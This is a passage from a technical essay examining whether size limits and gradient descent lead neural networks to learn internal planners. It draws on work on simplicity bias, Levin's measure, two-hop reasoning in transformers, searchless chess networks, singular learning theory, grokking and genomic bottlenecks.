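Language models have a similar bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic expressions, such as (i + 2) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to a sequence as the length of its shortest expression increased. The bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random parameters, produced repetitive sequences more often than chance would. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports a related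 result for functions of seven binary inputs. A network's error on unseen inputs must average 50% over all 2¹²⁸ such functions, but it is below 50% on the simpler ones.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models. They point out that with 20,000 held-back examples, a researcher can choose among 100 million models and expect the winner's error on new examples to be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. This doesn't conflict with what Wolpert proved about cross-validation. If the target were random, every model would have an error near 50% on both the held-back examples and new ones, so the guarantee would hold but the researcher would learn nothing from it. The guarantee is useful because some models do well on real held-back data, which almost never happens with random targets.

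This is good evidence that real tasks have regularities and that networks can exploit them, as the third step requires. It is weaker evidence for the fourth step, because each dataset can be simple without having much in common with the others. Two 1,000-bit targets can share at most 1,000 bits, and two picked at random from all targets of that complexity will share almost none. An image network may succeed on airline delays only because it is biased toward simple rules and a simple rule happens to fit, without reusing anything it would need for images. None of these datasets required planning, either.

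### The size of a general predictor

A program that learns every simple problem, instead of doing well on average, must be large. By Legg's theorem, a predictor that can eventually learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n minus a constant, even with unlimited time and data. The same lower bound applies to a policy whose rewards depend on predicting such sequences, so capping a policy's size also limits how general it can be.

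The bound is nearly exact, because Legg also constructs a predictor only slightly longer than the bound. It stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce endless sequences. At each step, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough output. It then predicts whatever comes next in an output that matches the observations so far. If n is 42,000 bits, the length of the city program, h takes about 42,032 bits.

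Nearly all of this predictor's length is therefore a single number. The predictor contains no city map or collection of useful routines, yet it can learn every sequence that a 42,000-bit program can generate. So a predictor can be general enough to need many bits without those bits forming components.

Legg's theorem is a worst-case result, so it has limited force against the simplicity-weighted averages. A short predictor might still learn every sequence that anyone encounters in practice.

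### What "general" can mean

The no-free-lunch theorems also figure in a public dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, dismissed the idea of general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" but accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem constrains any practical, finite system. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that the theorem invalidates definitions of AGI that claim true generality. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that any notion of general learning depends on a distribution of tasks.

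The two sides disagree more about what "general" means than about the mathematics. Both accept that no finite system does well at everything. The argument about planners requires only a system that does well over a stated distribution of environments.

Once that distribution is stated, the theorems affect the second and fourth steps. The right actions must follow some pattern for a short policy to succeed in more situations than a table of its size could hold. Tasks can share regularities only if the chosen environments supply them. A large or varied set of tasks doesn't guarantee either condition.

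The third step, which infers that a compact policy succeeds by using regularities, is stronger. Suppose that a 10,000-bit policy is right in 90% of a million situations with two actions each. If the target were random, the chance that any policy of that size would be this accurate would be below 2^(−520,000). Its success is therefore overwhelming evidence that the target has a pattern.

The no-free-lunch theorems are irrelevant to the fifth step. They treat a policy as a list of answers and a search algorithm as a sequence of tries, so they can't distinguish a planner from any other mechanism that produces the same behaviour.

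## The running time of search and the limits of network architecture

Description length measures how many bits a program takes up, but not how long it takes to run. In the city with 1,000 junctions, the map and search take 42,000 bits and the table of turns takes 1,998,000. But to choose a single turn, breadth-first search may have to examine all 1,000 junctions, while a driver with the table reads one entry. Short programs can be far slower than this. Vendrov suggests in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that the shortest sorting procedure is probably bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. For ten different items, that takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles.

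Some planning problems may be slow to solve even with the best possible planner. No known method quickly finds the shortest tour of a set of cities in every case, and one exists only if P equals NP, which is an open question. Finding a route within the city is much easier, and search is slow there only compared with looking up the route in a table.

### Charging for time as well as length

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for both length and time. If a program of ℓ bits prints x in t steps, its cost is ℓ + log₂ t, and Kt(x) is the lowest cost of any program that prints x:

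Kt(x) = min (ℓ + log₂ t)

Doubling a program's running time raises its Kt score by one, the same as adding one bit to its length. This rule comes from a search that runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length. A program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps then finishes after about 2^ℓ · t steps in total, and the logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ t. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because a program that runs for too long can't have the lowest score.

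Schmidhuber's speed prior uses the same idea to assign probabilities. It runs programs in phases, and in phase i a program of ℓ bits gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps. A program that needs t steps first finishes in phase ℓ + log₂ t. Phase i has a weight of 2^(−i), and each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ) within a phase, so the program's contribution is roughly

2^(−2ℓ) / t

Both measures give running time so little weight that it hardly affects the comparison in the city. Examining 1,000 junctions adds only 10 bits to the search's Kt value. The search would have to take about 2^1,956,000 steps before the table had the lower value.

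A penalty proportional to running time has more effect. For example, adding 20,000 bits of coordinates might let the search use straight-line distances and examine only 100 junctions.

| Policy | Length (bits) | Junctions examined | ℓ + log₂ t | Cost at 100 bits per junction | Cost at 100,000 bits per junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map and search | 42,000 | 1,000 | 42,010 | 142,000 | 100,042,000 |
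| Map, coordinates and search | 62,000 | 100 | 62,007 | 72,000 | 10,062,000 |
| Table of turns | 1,998,000 | 1 | 1,998,000 | 1,998,100 | 2,098,000 |

Plain search is best if the penalty for examining a junction is less than about 22 bits, and the table is best if it is more than about 19,600 bits. Between those values, the search with coordinates is best. A penalty on running time can therefore explain why a policy would contain heuristics.

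Levin's measure removes the advantage of blind search when there is only one answer to find. For the lock with a million combinations, the time needed to try them all adds 20 bits, as many as storing the right one takes. For 1,000 such locks, storing the combinations takes 20,000 bits, while searching for them takes up to a billion steps, which add only 30 bits. Even when running time is counted, a search routine that serves many tasks has a much lower total than a list of answers.

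### The dispute over learned search

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that penalizing a policy's length favours learned search, while penalizing its running time disfavours it. In their view, a policy that has learned to search does optimization work when it runs that could instead be done during training. A time penalty favours doing more of that work during training, which yields a precomputed policy made of finely tuned heuristics. They expect the same result when developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it.

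They also speculatively conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of logic gates) that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A circuit has no loops, so a routine used five times needs five sets of gates. The gate count therefore includes every step of a search, even the repeated ones.

Vendrov objects that search takes computation away from better policies. His objection assumes that modern training imposes a fixed limit on computation instead of a penalty. He gives the example of a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training optimizes the parameters to give the best approximate answers within those limits.

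Search would be at a disadvantage in the city with a budget of 100,000 bits and 50 junctions per decision. The table is too long for this budget, and both searches may run out of time. But a driver with the map and coordinates can look at the four neighbouring junctions and drive to the one nearest the destination. This often works, though the driver can get stuck going back and forth between two junctions.

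Vendrov allows an exception for randomized mazes with no shortcuts to learn, where search takes little more time than the alternatives, so a preference for simplicity could favor it. His argument also leaves room for policies that represent a goal and steer towards it, as a thermostat does. When a commenter suggested that networks would learn heuristics and use them to search more efficiently, Vendrov agreed that they might, but he would not call a policy very search-like if it made five small improvements to a nearly correct answer.

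Wentworth replied that good search, which uses recursion and heuristics from problem relaxation, takes much less computation than generating and testing whole plans. A planner can also store answers to recurring subproblems. If a plan consists of ten choices with ten options each, there are 10 billion plans to test, but a planner that can settle each choice separately needs only 100 tests. Wentworth thinks most of the work in solving a large problem is reducing it to small ones like these, after which trial and error is good enough.

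Vendrov accepted the point about heuristics, but accepted the one about recursion only for recurrent networks, which apply the same parameters repeatedly. He noted that transformers, the standard architecture, do not. He still denied that training favours short descriptions at all. Apart from that, the disagreement depends on whether a network can reuse its own parameters.

### Facts stored twice

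A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. Information can only move up the stack during a single pass. If the network uses a routine in layer 3 and needs to apply it again to the result in layer 9, it must store the routine in both places. The rule for when sharing saves bits assumed that a program could call a stored fragment again for a few bits. Within one pass of a transformer, a second call in sequence can take as many bits as the first.

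Questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" test this, because the second lookup needs the result of the first. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 invented facts about each of 2,000 entities, and on answers to some of the two-step questions. The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but could then answer at most 9% of new two-step questions. After roughly 50 times as much training, it could answer nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues altered the network's internal states, watched the answers change, and found that the lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers looked up the second, using another copy of the facts.

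Storing each fact twice still takes less space than memorizing every answer. The training data had 7.2 two-step answers per fact, so memorizing everything would mean storing 8.2 items per fact instead of two. Wang and colleagues attribute the network's gradual change of method to this difference. The training data also included facts that never appeared in a two-step question, and the network failed to combine these even after 2 million training steps. The researchers argue that nothing in training rewarded the network for copying those facts into its upper layers. When they made the upper four layers share parameters with the lower four, the network slowly learned to combine these facts. A standard transformer did not have this problem when comparing two people's ages, because it could look up both ages at the same depth, from one copy.

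Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for the second copy by measuring how much networks stored. For 1,000 people with 17 relations each, and 10 bits to name a person, the possibilities are:

| Method | Bits |
|---|---|
| Every fact once | 170,000 |
| Every fact twice | 340,000 |
| Every two-step answer separately | 2,890,000 |

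In networks of 250,000 to 15 million parameters that answered directly, the measurements fitted two copies best. That fit assumes a capacity of two bits per parameter, although the networks stored only about 1.6 when they learned single facts. Attempts to read the intermediate person, such as Bob's mother, from the networks' internal states also failed. The networks' mistakes are stronger evidence, because a network could use a fact in a two-step question only if that fact had appeared in the same position during training.

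Some small networks never learned to combine facts. In a version with four relations, they filled their capacity with separate two-step answers. Storing the single facts would have let them perform much better, but they would first have had to lose answers they had already stored. The size limit kept these networks at something close to a lookup table, whereas in the five-step argument a size limit is a reason for a policy to reuse its parts.

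Storage in the wrong layers does not fully explain these failures. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment that trained selected layers so that the first fact was stored in lower layers than the second, but the model still could not connect them. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) similarly finds that training a network on facts in the position where it performs the second lookup is not enough on its own.

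### Shortcuts through a shallow network

A network may not need a repeated routine if it can replace a long sequence of steps with a few rounds of parallel work. Suppose a machine with a few internal states receives 16 inputs, each of which changes its state. Processing the inputs one at a time takes 16 steps. But each input amounts to a rule that turns old states into new ones, so a network can combine neighbouring rules in pairs, keep combining the results in the same way, and reach the final state in four rounds.

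Liu and colleagues proved in 2023 that transformers can follow any finite automaton in this way, using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. They also trained networks that learned such shortcuts, though the shortcuts could fail on unfamiliar inputs. A network can therefore track its environment correctly without containing a routine that predicts one step and runs again for the next. Its world model may be structured quite differently from the simulator a programmer would write.

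Nobody knows how much planning a shallow network can replace. *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) compares trained networks to constant-depth circuits designed by a long computation beforehand. It notes that no one has ruled out that such circuits, at moderate size, can solve even problems in NEXP, a class that includes problems known to need exponential time. It would be very surprising if they could, but fixed depth alone doesn't prove that a precomputed policy must perform worse than a planner.

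### Networks that loop

A looped transformer runs its results through the same layers several times, so one copy of a routine can serve every step. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025), with two layers and 7 million parameters, solved 45% of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test. A version with 5 million parameters solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus, while a 27-million-parameter network that answered in a single pass solved none. These scores show that reusing parameters can improve performance more than adding them, but they don't show whether the network compares candidate moves.

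*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) applies this architecture to two-step facts. According to the paper, standard transformers fail because the result of the first lookup appears in a form that the later layers can't use. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that looped networks can combine facts that they never had to combine in training. Running more loops lets them follow longer chains of facts, but too many loops make the answers worse.

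Looping does not guarantee reliable reuse. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped transformer learned all its training facts and used its second loop to combine them, as intended. But it was much less reliable on combinations unlike those in training, even though the intermediate answer was available before the second loop and the same layers could recall each individual fact.

### Reasoning written out token by token

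Language models can also loop by writing. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for its next pass, which starts again from the lowest layer. Once the model has written that Bob's mother is Ann, the same layers that looked up Bob's mother can look up Ann's boss. With 100 layers and 10,000 written tokens, a model can run up to a million layers in sequence while storing only 100.

Johnston and colleagues found that networks that wrote out the intermediate step stored more information than they could have if they had kept two copies of the facts, and approached the amount expected with a single copy. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that networks trained on written steps combined facts they had only seen separately with nearly 100% accuracy, better than the paper's own looped transformer. But in Johnston and colleagues' experiments, even with written steps, no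 network could answer a two-step question about a person who had never been the starting point of one in training.

Written reasoning weakens Vendrov's objection for current models. His fixed budget applies to a single pass, but a reasoning model can use more computation on a harder problem by writing more. It can write down a plan, find a fault in it and try another, using the same parameters each time. This gives it the recurrence that he required for the argument from recursion, even if its network is an ordinary transformer. However, every token takes another pass, so training that rewards short answers again favours working things out in advance.

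When a model plans in writing, the planner may not be internal, because the text holds the candidate plans and intermediate results while the network supplies one step at a time. A count of such a policy's parts has to include the loop that feeds its writing back to it. The model may also have learned to plan in writing by imitating people who do so, in which case its planning is not evidence that a limit on size produced the planner.

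### Chess without search

Chess shows how well a precomputed policy can perform. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess engine, would rate each move. Stockfish produced 15.3 billion ratings for positions from 10 million games, using the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. When it plays, the network rates every legal move once and chooses the best, without exploring what might follow each move.

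Memorization can't explain the network's success, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The network's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 2895 in fast online games against people but 2299 in a tournament against other programs. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski advise against calling such networks grandmasters in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), because online ratings tend to be high and nobody has tested the networks in long games.

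In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller network to imitate the search of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. They used the 2299 rating to fix their scale, so the results are roughly comparable.

| Player | How it chooses a move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, older network | One pass | 2292 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | Rates each legal move | 2299 |
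| Chessformer, 191 million parameters | One pass | 2374 |
| Chessformer, 191 million parameters | Rates each legal move | 2466 |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | Search | 2711 |
| Leela, older network | Search with 400 simulations | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Search | 2935 |

The network trained on Stockfish is 412 rating points below the version of Stockfish it learned from, which would be expected to score about 91% against it. Chessformer, choosing each move in one pass, narrowed the gap with under 2% as much computation per move. Miłosz and colleagues then trained Chessformer further through self-play without search, which added only about 17 points.

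These precomputed policies are not compact. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 270 million parameters can hold about a billion bits. A program with the rules of chess and an exhaustive search would take only a few thousand bits and play perfectly, but it would never finish its first move. That program still has a lower Kt than the network, because examining all of the roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games, by Claude Shannon's estimate, would add only about 400 bits. Choosing the network makes sense only if running time is penalized much more heavily or has a fixed limit.

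Strong play without an explicit search does not show whether the network looks ahead internally. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks of equal size and found that those with 8 or more layers solved about 80% of puzzles, while those with 2 or 4 layers solved 55% and 41%. Extra depth might let a network work through more moves, but 32 layers were no better than 16. Chessformer's accuracy falls as the solution gets longer. It solved 99.9% of positions with a forced mate in one move, 92.6% with a mate in three and 58.0% with a mate in five.

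When Chessformer failed a puzzle, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time, so checking even a few candidates might correct many of its mistakes. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a single network was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. The top engines still use a trained network to judge positions and a search to explore them.

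## Whether training selects for short descriptions

Compression can produce a planner in a network with spare capacity only if training itself favours short policies, because a size limit does not force such a network to compress. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce error on the training data. It does not measure description length, so any preference for short policies must arise indirectly.

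### The parameter-volume argument

Wentworth argues that training is more likely to find policies that need fewer parameters, because they leave more parameters free to vary and so fill more of parameter space, the set of all possible parameter settings.

Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, each either 0 or 1. A policy that requires specific values for 100 of them, and works whatever the other 900 are, occupies 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of parameter space, while one that requires specific values for 300 occupies 2⁻³⁰⁰. A random draw of parameters is therefore 2²⁰⁰ times as likely to produce the policy with the shorter description.

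This calculation compares one short policy with one long one, but there may be many more long policies than short ones. If more than 2²⁰⁰ 300-parameter policies do well in training, a successful random draw will more often be one of them than the short policy. Heuristics combine in many ways, so a great many long policies could do as well in training as a planner. The argument therefore also depends on the training tasks being varied enough to rule out most of the long policies.

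Gradient descent doesn't draw settings at random either. Vladimir Nesov, replying to Vendrov under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argued that it starts from a random setting and selects by behaviour, so it should still tend to end up with behaviours that fill more of the parameter space. Vendrov's counterexample was a model made of a single matrix of parameters. Each matrix gives a different behaviour, which in general has no shorter description than the matrix itself, so there is almost no pressure towards short descriptions. In networks with several layers, more settings can produce the same behaviour. For instance, if later layers ignore a unit's output, all the parameters feeding into that unit can change without affecting what the network does.

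### Three measures of size

Disputes over whether networks are "simple" often run together three quantities:

- the number of parameters
- the effective description length of the weights, meaning the bits needed to specify the parameters precisely enough to preserve the network's performance
- the Kolmogorov complexity of the behaviour, which doesn't depend on how the network produces it

Suppose two networks, each with 10 million parameters, give the same turns in the city with 1,000 junctions. One stores the table of turns, and the other contains a map and a search procedure.

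| Measure | Network with the table | Network with map and search |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 million | 10 million |
| Effective description length | about 2 million bits | 42,000 bits or more |
| Complexity of the behaviour | at most 42,000 bits | at most 42,000 bits |

Only the effective description length distinguishes the table from the planner, so training would have to keep that length small. If a transformer stores the same routine in more than one layer, every copy counts toward the length.

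### Random networks and simple functions

Researchers can test the volume argument directly by drawing parameters at random and recording which function each network computes. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this in 2018 for functions that turn a string of binary inputs into a 0 or a 1. They estimated a function's complexity, K, by compressing the list of its outputs with a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns. A function's probability was at most about

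2^(−aK + b)

where a and b are constants. Simple functions were therefore exponentially more likely. But the researchers could not vary the strength of this bias much, so they could not show that it was the reason networks generalize.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) reports that, in networks with a particular activation function, drawing the parameters from a wider distribution weakens the bias toward simple functions. In 100 million random draws from a narrow distribution, the probability of a given function of seven binary inputs fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, so these effects cancelled and every level of complexity was about equally likely. With a wide distribution, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous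 that most draws produced one.

This difference persisted after training. After learning 64 of the 128 outputs perfectly, the networks predicted the rest. Strongly biased networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while weakly biased ones learned functions more complex than the target and made many more errors when the target was simple. Both did badly on very complex targets. Widening the distribution also worsened performance on two standard image datasets.

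These experiments are good evidence that simple functions fill more of parameter space and that training inherits this bias. They are weaker evidence that training favours planners, because a Lempel–Ziv compressor can miss regularities that a program would exploit. A short program can generate the turns in an irregular city, but the compressor might barely shorten a list of them. A bias towards visibly repetitive outputs could make such a list as improbable as real noise.

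### How precisely a network must set its parameters

Lucius Bushnaq, replying to Vendrov in the comments on Wentworth's post, connected simplicity to the shape of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. His calculations suggested that a network with fewer independent features sits in a broader optimum, where larger changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly. He thought this sounded like a measure of complexity, though not necessarily Kolmogorov complexity.

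Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this breadth. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the optimum. As ε gets smaller, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Picking out a region of volume V takes −log₂ V bits, so specifying the parameters to within a loss of ε takes about

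λ log₂(1/ε) bits.

With two parameters, a and b, and an ε of one in a million, log₂(1/ε) is about 20. The cost then depends on how the loss rises around the optimum:

| Rise in loss | Region within ε | λ | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | a small disc | 1 | 20 |
| a² | a thin strip, with b free | ½ | 10 |
| a⁴ | a wider strip, with b free | ¼ | 5 |

When every parameter matters, as in the first row, λ is half the number of parameters, and redundancy makes it smaller. Bushnaq's calculations used curvature, which would miss part of this effect. In the last row, for example, the curvature at the optimum is zero in both directions, although changing a eventually raises the loss.

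Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that a two-part message, which first specifies a model and then uses it to encode n data points, needs about λ log n more bits than the best possible code for the data. They also compared λ with compressibility in Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. To estimate λ, they moved the parameters randomly around their trained values and measured the average rise in loss. To measure compressibility, they rounded all the parameters to fewer and fewer evenly spaced values until the loss had risen by 0.5.

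Models with a larger λ needed finer rounding. The relationship was close to linear over a wide range of training steps, with an R² of 0.98, although the fits leave out some checkpoints. Rounding was allowed to raise the loss by 0.5, which is a generous tolerance. If the loss is in the usual natural-logarithm units, that increase cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by 39%.

The theoretical link between λ and rounding is also looser than the fit suggests. Urdshals and colleagues compare the volume of a rounding cell with V(ε), but a cell can be small enough in volume and still not fit inside the region. In the second row of the table, an ideal code uses 10 bits for a and none for b, but rounding both parameters equally takes about 10 bits for each because the region is a thin strip.

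λ rose during training, so the models became harder to compress as they learned. This doesn't rule out a preference for short descriptions among policies that perform equally well, but it does show that the training data can demand longer and longer ones.

### How far trained networks shrink

Vendrov objected to the volume argument on practical grounds. He argued that if training favoured compact policies, developers should be able to distil a model like GPT-3 into one with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters by training a smaller network to imitate it. He thought that in practice they managed perhaps a factor of two before performance collapsed. Bushnaq answered that an optimum with half its directions completely flat is already very large. In the network of 1,000 binary parameters, a policy that leaves half of them free has 2⁵⁰⁰ settings. He also doubted that free directions always line up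 with individual parameters, as they must before developers can delete any. For example, if the loss depends only on a + b, the two parameters can vary freely as long as their sum stays the same, but removing either one may change the loss.

Some networks can be compressed much further than Vendrov's factor of two. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, note that pruning, which deletes unimportant parameters, can remove 90% of them with minimal loss of accuracy. Their own method compressed an image classifier 92-fold with a noticeable loss in performance, and a network that plays a video game 492-fold with almost none. These networks had only a few million parameters, so the results don't refute Vendrov's estimate for large language models.

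Rounding saves bits without removing any parameters. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, so a 16-bit network filled to capacity takes up about 4.4 times as many bits as the information it stores. Compressing it by much more than this factor would lose some of that information.

A language model that barely compresses might still have short routines. Its training text contains more facts than it can hold, so it may fill whatever capacity its routines leave free with those facts. A high compression ratio doesn't show that a model contains a planner either, since a table with many repeated entries also compresses well.

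### Small weights and short descriptions

Vendrov's other objection was that training favours small weights instead of short programs. Developers commonly use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters (the squared L2 norm). He said a proof that the two preferences are roughly equivalent would change his mind.

Training does favor the shorter description in some cases of grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later. According to *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), the complexity of a memorized solution grows with the number of training examples, while that of a general rule stays constant. The general rule reaches the same training loss with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually removes the memorized answers.

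DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured description length during this transition. They removed as much detail from a network's parameters as they could without changing its loss by more than a fixed amount, then compressed what was left. In networks regularized with a penalty on complexity, the compressed size rose during memorization and fell as the network generalized. Unregularized networks never generalized, and their compressed size stayed large. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) reports a similar fall in a different measure of complexity, although on one task the measure briefly rose again after the network had generalized.

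DeMoss and colleagues also explain why weight decay doesn't guarantee a short description. A parameter between 0 and r with precision δ can hold log₂(r/δ) bits, or about 10 bits when r is 1 and δ is 0.001. Halving every parameter reduces the L2 penalty by 75% but saves only one of the 10 bits per parameter. A network can therefore keep its weights small and still store a lot of information in their later digits. To prevent this, DeMoss and colleagues added random noise to the weights during training.

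*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) tested the two preferences against each other. For each of six simple formal languages, an evolutionary search started from a small network that predicted the next symbol perfectly and modified it under different penalties. One penalty was the network's description length, which counts its units, connections and weights. Weights are written as fractions, so 1/10 has a shorter description than 1117/50,000 although it is larger. The table gives each surviving network's length in bits and how far its loss on test strings exceeded the theoretical minimum.

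| Penalty | Matched brackets of two types | Small fragment of English |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 579 bits, 0% | 870 bits, 0% |
| Description length | 327 bits, 2.0% | 414 bits, 2.0% |
| L1 (sum of absolute weights) | 1,629 bits, 16.1% | 1,215 bits, 12.6% |
| L2 | 2,248 bits, 21.3% | 1,330 bits, 21.0% |
| None, with a cap on length | 1,757 bits, 12.5% | 2,625 bits, 39.4% |

The networks selected under the standard penalties were longer than the originals and had begun to fit accidental patterns in the training strings. Gradient descent also lengthened the descriptions, by a factor of 20 to 35, in the three languages where Abudy and colleagues could use it. All of this growth was in the weights because the architecture was fixed. Test loss rose much less, to at most 5% above the minimum. These results are strong evidence against treating small weights as equivalent to short descriptions,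 at least in tiny networks.

The bracket network also shows a risk in favouring short descriptions. The search replaced a perfect solution with one that was 252 bits shorter, because the replacement added only about 9 bits on the training strings. Training could likewise select a cruder policy over a general planner if the training tasks seldom needed the planner's full generality.

Abudy and colleagues could not use their description-length penalty with gradient descent, because it isn't differentiable. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, devised a differentiable one for transformers. They prove that there are description-length objectives for transformers whose minimum approaches the best that any program could achieve, up to a constant, as the network's time and memory grow. In the proof, the transformer stores a program in extra input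 tokens and uses its remaining weights to interpret it. On an algorithmic task, their differentiable objective favoured a short, hand-built solution that generalized well, but standard training from random parameters failed to find such a solution.

Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can reach a learned search algorithm only if there is a path along which performance keeps improving, or nearly so. A large part of the algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all, in which case even a strong preference for short policies would not be enough for gradient descent to reach it.

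### The genome as a bottleneck

Evolution provides a clearer case of selection for short descriptions. It selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly, so there is pressure to compress that structure. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "information funnel." Gradient descent sets each parameter directly and has no such funnel. A search over network architectures might have one, because it would have to learn a single rule for building networks that handle many problems.

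*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the size of the human genome with the information needed to list every connection in the brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes 37 bits, so a full list takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, which hold two bits each, so the list is roughly 600,000 times too long to fit. The genome must instead contain rules for wiring the brain. A roundworm's genome could store its full wiring, because a table of which of its 302 neurons connect takes about 91,000 bits and the genome can hold about 200 million.

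In Zador's example, rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, much like the driver who maps each new city on arrival. The pups are born with the ability to make maps but learn the content of each one. This fits the idea that a bottleneck favours a shared procedure for building world models. But even an unlimited genome could not contain a map of a burrow that did not yet exist, so the need to learn maps doesn't depend on the bottleneck.

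The limit on genome size is also not fixed. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as the human one. Vendrov accepts that the genome selects for low Kolmogorov complexity, and suggests that future training methods might have a similar bottleneck if many separate computers had to share updates over slow connections. Another participant in the discussion thought Vendrov overestimated the importance of the genome bottleneck, since search is useful to humans whether or not it saves space in the genome.

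Shuvaev and colleagues built an artificial version in which a small network, the "genome", generates the weights of a much larger one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, and the genome takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. Training alternates between the two networks. The large network trains on its task, the genome trains to reproduce the resulting weights, and the large network starts again from the reproduced weights.

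A genome of 1,973 parameters generated a network of 636,010 parameters for recognizing handwritten digits. Without further training, this network classified 94% of new digits correctly, compared with about 98% for an ordinary trained network. A network generated from a genome of 613 parameters classified 79% correctly. For colour photographs of animals and vehicles, a genome 92 times smaller than its network gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training.

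Compression helped with only some new tasks. A network started from the digit genome learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one started from random weights. The photograph genome helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the copied weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The reusable parts were therefore in the early layers, which detect general visual features.

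They also trained a simulated cheetah to run. Without compression, it often learned to tumble or slide on its back. After 4.9-fold compression it ran normally, and it adapted faster when they increased gravity by 50%. This test is the closest to the policies in the five-step argument, and compression favoured behaviour that transferred. But they didn't test whether the network predicted the effects of its movements or compared alternatives.

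The artificial genome also doesn't reuse routines across layers, which a planner would need. Each layer of the large network has its own generating network, so a routine that two layers need takes up space twice. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest a single genome for all the layers as a next step.

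## What has been found inside networks trained on many tasks

If training produces shared components, researchers should be able to find a part that a network uses for several tasks, and show that disabling it worsens performance on all of them. The clearest case so far comes from small recurrent networks that neuroscientists trained on laboratory tasks.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single networks on 15 tasks. In each task the network receives one or more directions on a circle and must respond at the right time. In one task it must remember a direction and then point the same way, and in another it must point the opposite way. An extra input identifies the task.

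The networks reused patterns of activity that each carry out one computation, which Driscoll and colleagues call dynamical motifs. For example, the networks used the same ring attractor, a ring of nearly stable states with one for each direction, in several tasks that involve remembering a direction. The ring persisted as the researchers gradually changed the task input from one memory task's value to another's.

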